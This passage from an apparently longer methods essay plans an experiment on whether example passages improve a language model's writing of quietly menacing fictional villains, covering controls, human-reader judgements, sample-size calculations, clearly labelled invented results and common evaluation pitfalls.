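Twenty of the briefs call for villains whose motive, method and setting differ from those in the passages. In one, a mountain guide called Hanna Rusk believes that careless people don't deserve rescue. She notices that her client has tied his rope badly, and she says nothing. In a good version she might unclip herself from the rope they share and pour some tea. Another twenty briefs, including Pruett's, call for villains more like those in the passages. If only this second group improves, the effect doesn't extend far beyond villains similar to the examples.

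The written description is a control that tests whether telling the model what is wanted is enough. It might explain that the villain stays kind, that his remarks reveal what he could do, and that neither he nor the narrator ever states the threat. It shouldn't include any sample lines. If it works as well as the passages, the model didn't need examples of the technique.

The passages without villains control for a general improvement in prose. Twenty pages by good writers may improve a model's sentences, and a better-written Pruett may frighten readers more even if he is no colder. The control passages are also as long as the villain passages, so any harm from a long prompt should affect both.

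The crude passages, about men like Kell, who hits people with a wrench, test whether any nasty passage would have the same effect as the villain passages. If they only make the model write more shouting, the restraint in the villain passages matters. If they also make it write restrained menace more often, that is strong evidence of a retained skill, because the crude passages contain no restraint to learn from.

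A tester who can see the model's scores for every possible next word could add contrastive decoding as a sixth condition.

### What to measure

The tester counts refusals for each prompt, then asks again until the model writes a complete scene to judge. Dropping the refused prompts would make a model that refused the hardest ones look better than it is.

Human readers provide the main measure. Each reader sees two scenes written from the same brief, one with the brief alone and one with another prompt. The scenes appear in random order, and readers don't know which is which. One group picks the character they would less like to be alone with, which measures menace. A different group picks the character who more sincerely believes something about right and wrong that most people would reject, which measures moral divergence. The groups are separate so that a reader's fear of a character can't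 influence their answer about its morals.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a similar method, with seven students choosing between the stories in 60 pairs. It also gives a good reason not to replace the readers with a model. Its AI judge preferred the story from the reasoning model in 98.3 percent of pairs, but the students gave those stories only 55.2 percent of their votes. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model scored stories differently from people on all 11 aspects of creativity and favoured those written by models.

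A model can still score character fidelity, which is a more mechanical job, by listing departures from the brief as the judge did for Yi and colleagues. The tester should leave out their bonus for extra turns so that longer scenes don't score higher.

To check for copied wording, the tester could adapt a rule from *StoryScope* (2026), which looked for human stories that models might have memorised. It flagged a generated story that shared a run of 13 words with the matching human story, after allowing for chance matches with unrelated stories. It flagged 0.43 to 1.17 percent of stories, depending on the model. The rule would miss shorter borrowings, such as the nine words about adding a line at the bottom of a letter that Pruett might take from Mrs Tarrant, so the tester also needs a checklist of borrowed plot features.

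### How many judgements

If a prompt makes no difference, readers should choose its scenes about 50 percent of the time. Suppose instead that it makes one scene in five clearly more frightening and leaves the rest unchanged. Readers would choose all of the improved scenes and half of the others:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

A 60 percent win rate is therefore a reasonable target. The main comparison is between villain passages that win 60 percent of the time and passages without villains that win 50 percent. The usual standards are 5 percent significance, which means a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of finding a difference that is really there. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the formula for the number of judgements in each condition:

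n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly different formula, which yields 388, so about 390 is a sensible figure. Detecting smaller effects takes far more judgements, with about 1,560 per condition needed to tell 50 from 55 percent.

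The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, and they rarely are. A reader who finds quiet villains dull will choose the louder scene in pair after pair, so ten choices by that reader contain less information than one choice each by ten people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of judgements per reader and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one reader's judgements are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's to 1 for identical. If each reader judges ten pairs and the ICC is 0.1, the correction is 1.9 and the 390 judgements become 741.

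The correction can be much larger. In *The story vs the storyteller*, Henry, Feng and colleagues (2021) had 48 patients each rate 24 short video stories about cutting down on opioids. Assuming an ICC between 0.5 and 0.7, they calculated that the 1,152 ratings were equivalent to only 92 to 67 independent ones.

A similar problem arises when several readers judge the same pair. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, GPT-5's stories won 60 percent of 140 judgements against GPT-4o's. If those judgements had been independent, the 95 percent interval would have been about 52 to 68 percent, which looks like a real preference. After allowing for repeated readers and stories, the interval was 43 to 78 percent, which includes an even split. A villain test should therefore use many readers and many scenes, with only a few judgements per reader and per scene.

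Running every comparison at full size would take over 20,000 judgements, because there are 13 prompts to compare with the brief alone, two groups of villains and two questions. Few publishers would pay for that. It would also produce 52 win rates, of which two or three would probably differ significantly from 50 percent by chance. The tester should choose one main comparison before seeing any results, such as menace in the unlike villains with 20 passages of each kind, and treat the rest as supporting evidence from smaller samples.

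Readers could also compare the scenes from the two main prompts directly. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the number of judgements needed for 90 percent power as 2.63/δ², where δ is the win rate's distance from 50 percent. For a 60 percent win rate, that is 263 judgements in total. Direct comparison takes less work, but it doesn't show whether either prompt beats the brief alone.

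### Four possible results

The table shows four invented sets of results. The menace and moral divergence scores are the percentages of readers who chose the scene over one written from the brief alone. Arrows show the change from no passages to 20 villain passages.

| Invented results | Early jump | Slow growth | More aggression | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menace, unlike villains, with 1, 5, 20 and 100 villain passages | 59, 67, 68, 67 | 50, 51, 52, 53 | 51, 49, 47, 46 | 49, 50, 51, 50 |
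| Menace, similar villains, with 1, 5, 20 and 100 villain passages | 61, 69, 70, 69 | 51, 54, 62, 73 | 50, 48, 47, 45 | 50, 51, 49, 50 |
| Moral divergence, unlike villains, 20 villain passages | 65 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Menace, unlike villains, description only | 62 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Menace, unlike villains, 20 passages without villains | 51 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Menace, unlike villains, 20 crude passages | 58 | 47 | 46 | 49 |
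| Refusals (%) | 12 → 2 | 12 → 9 | 12 → 1 | 12 → 12 |
| Openly aggressive scenes (%) | 30 → 14 | 30 → 27 | 30 → 66 | 30 → 31 |
| Character fidelity, unlike villains | 2.6 → 3.4 | 2.6 → 2.7 | 2.6 → 2.3 | 2.6 → 2.6 |
| Scenes with copied wording or plot, 100 villain passages (%) | 1 | 11 | 2 | 1 |

The early jump is the best evidence that the model still has the skill. Five passages produce nearly all of the improvement, and Rusk improves almost as much as Pruett, although no passage contains a mountain or a silent villain. General improvement in the prose can't explain this, because the passages without villains reach only 51 percent.

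The strongest rival explanation is that the model very quickly learned one broad lesson, "Leave the threat unspoken." That lesson suits a silent guide as well as a kindly landlady, and a capable model might learn it from a single page. The description can't rule this out, since it states the same rule. The crude passages are better evidence. They contain no restraint but still raise menace to 58 percent, so at least some of the restraint must have come from the model. If they had scored 46 percent, the rival explanation would be much harder to dismiss.

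Pruett keeps improving up to 100 passages while Rusk hardly changes, and the model borrows wording or plot in 11 percent of scenes. Such slow growth looks like learning from the passages. But the model may already be able to write a silent villain and fail to infer, after a hundred talkative ones, that one would be acceptable. To check, the tester can write a new description of menace through silence and inaction and give it to the model without any passages. If Rusk then wins 60 percent of the time, the model already had that skill. If she stays at 50 percent, learning or copying remains the better explanation for Pruett.

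In the third column, refusals almost disappear and two-thirds of the scenes are now openly aggressive, but menace doesn't rise. The villain passages and the crude ones have nearly the same effect, as if only the hostility they share influenced the model's output.

The readers may be the problem, though. People who equate danger with noise would give the same menace scores to a model that had become very good at restraint, although they wouldn't cause the rise in open aggression. To check the readers, the tester can mix in some human-written pairs, each with one quiet villain and one shouting one, after experienced fiction readers have agreed that the quiet one is more frightening. If the test's readers usually pick the shouting villain, their other choices are weak evidence about restrained menace.

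No change is the hardest result to interpret. The model may have lost the skill, but as Gan explains, finding no difference doesn't by itself show whether there was no effect or the sample was too small to detect one. Lee estimates that if a model wins 56 percent of 50 pilot judgements, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 731 judgements. With 390 independent judgements and a win rate of 50 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from about 45 to 55 percent, so the tester can rule out a ten-point improvement but not a three-point one.

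The strongest alternative explanation to lost skill is that the model still has the skill but the passages didn't bring it out, either because the crossover point lies beyond 100 passages or because the developer trained the model to resist examples. Contrastive decoding or a little fine-tuning might still reveal it. The model's villains may also have been good already, leaving little room to improve. The tester can check this by having readers compare the scenes written from the brief alone with scenes by professional writers.

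Real results may well be mixed. If menace rose to 65 percent and moral divergence stayed at 50 percent, for instance, the model would have learned or recovered how to write a villain's frightening manner, but not the beliefs to go with it. Pruett would unsettle Dr Renshaw throughout dinner while still knowing that he was doing wrong.

### Mistakes that can mislead

Well-known villains can make a model look more skilled than it is. Given a page about Iago, it may also draw on the rest of *Othello* and several centuries of criticism. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced famous characters' names with a placeholder and had models play them from their profiles. GPT-4o's average score for character consistency fell from 2.88 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by only 0.02, and Llama 3.1's didn't fall.

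These effects are small, but the method left other characters' names in. A model playing an unnamed boy whose friends are Ron and Hermione can probably guess who he is. New passages would be safer than disguised ones. Ten writers could each supply ten passages of each kind, though they would have to write 120,000 words in total.

The order of the passages also matters. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with the same examples in different orders, and then with different examples in the same order. Scores typically varied by 2.0 percentage points with the order and by 2.3 with the choice of examples. An order that worked well for one set of maths problems gave no advantage on another, so there is little point in searching for the best order. The tester should shuffle the passages for every scene and, for the smaller sets, also draw a new selection each time.

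Large sets of example passages need shuffling too. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that order mattered less as they added classification examples but more as they added worked examples of reasoning. Nobody seems to know whether fiction is more like classification or reasoning in this respect.

Readers may prefer a scene because it is longer, not because its villain is more menacing. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested spoken conversations, measured a 12.9 percent bias towards longer replies in human judges and a 17.3 percent bias in AI judges. If the passages lead the model to write longer scenes, that alone could raise their win rate. The tester should set a length in the brief, pair scenes of similar length and check whether the longer one still tends to win. Sentence length may also affect the results, since the students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological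 Depth in Large Language Models?* tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences. This is another reason to take the passages without villains from the same authors as the villain passages.

A set of 100 passages may be too long for the model to use well. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on prompts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In one task, the model read a chess player's past games and predicted the player's next move in a new one. More games should make this easier, and some models improved on tasks of this kind at moderate lengths, but performance then declined at longer lengths.

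Researchers disagree about the cause of such declines. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* found that even blank space between the facts and the question lowered performance. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) instead attributes most of the loss in finding information to passages that compete with the right one. Both problems could affect a villain test. If scenes get worse with 100 passages of either kind, length is the likelier cause. If they get worse only with the 100 villain passages, the model may be mixing up the new villain with the others, and character fidelity should drop as Hanna Rusk takes on their details, such as a lodger or an ironing board.

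Stopping at too few passages can hide an effect. In the slow-growth case, a tester who stopped at five would see win rates of 51 and 54 percent and probably report no change, even though Pruett's win rate would have reached 73 percent with 100 passages. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) tested sets of 1 to 20 examples and found that most of the improvement came within the first eight, but performance could still vary at 20. It also found that a single example could leave a model worse off than none, depending on which one it was. The results for one passage should therefore come from many different passages, not just the tester's favourite.
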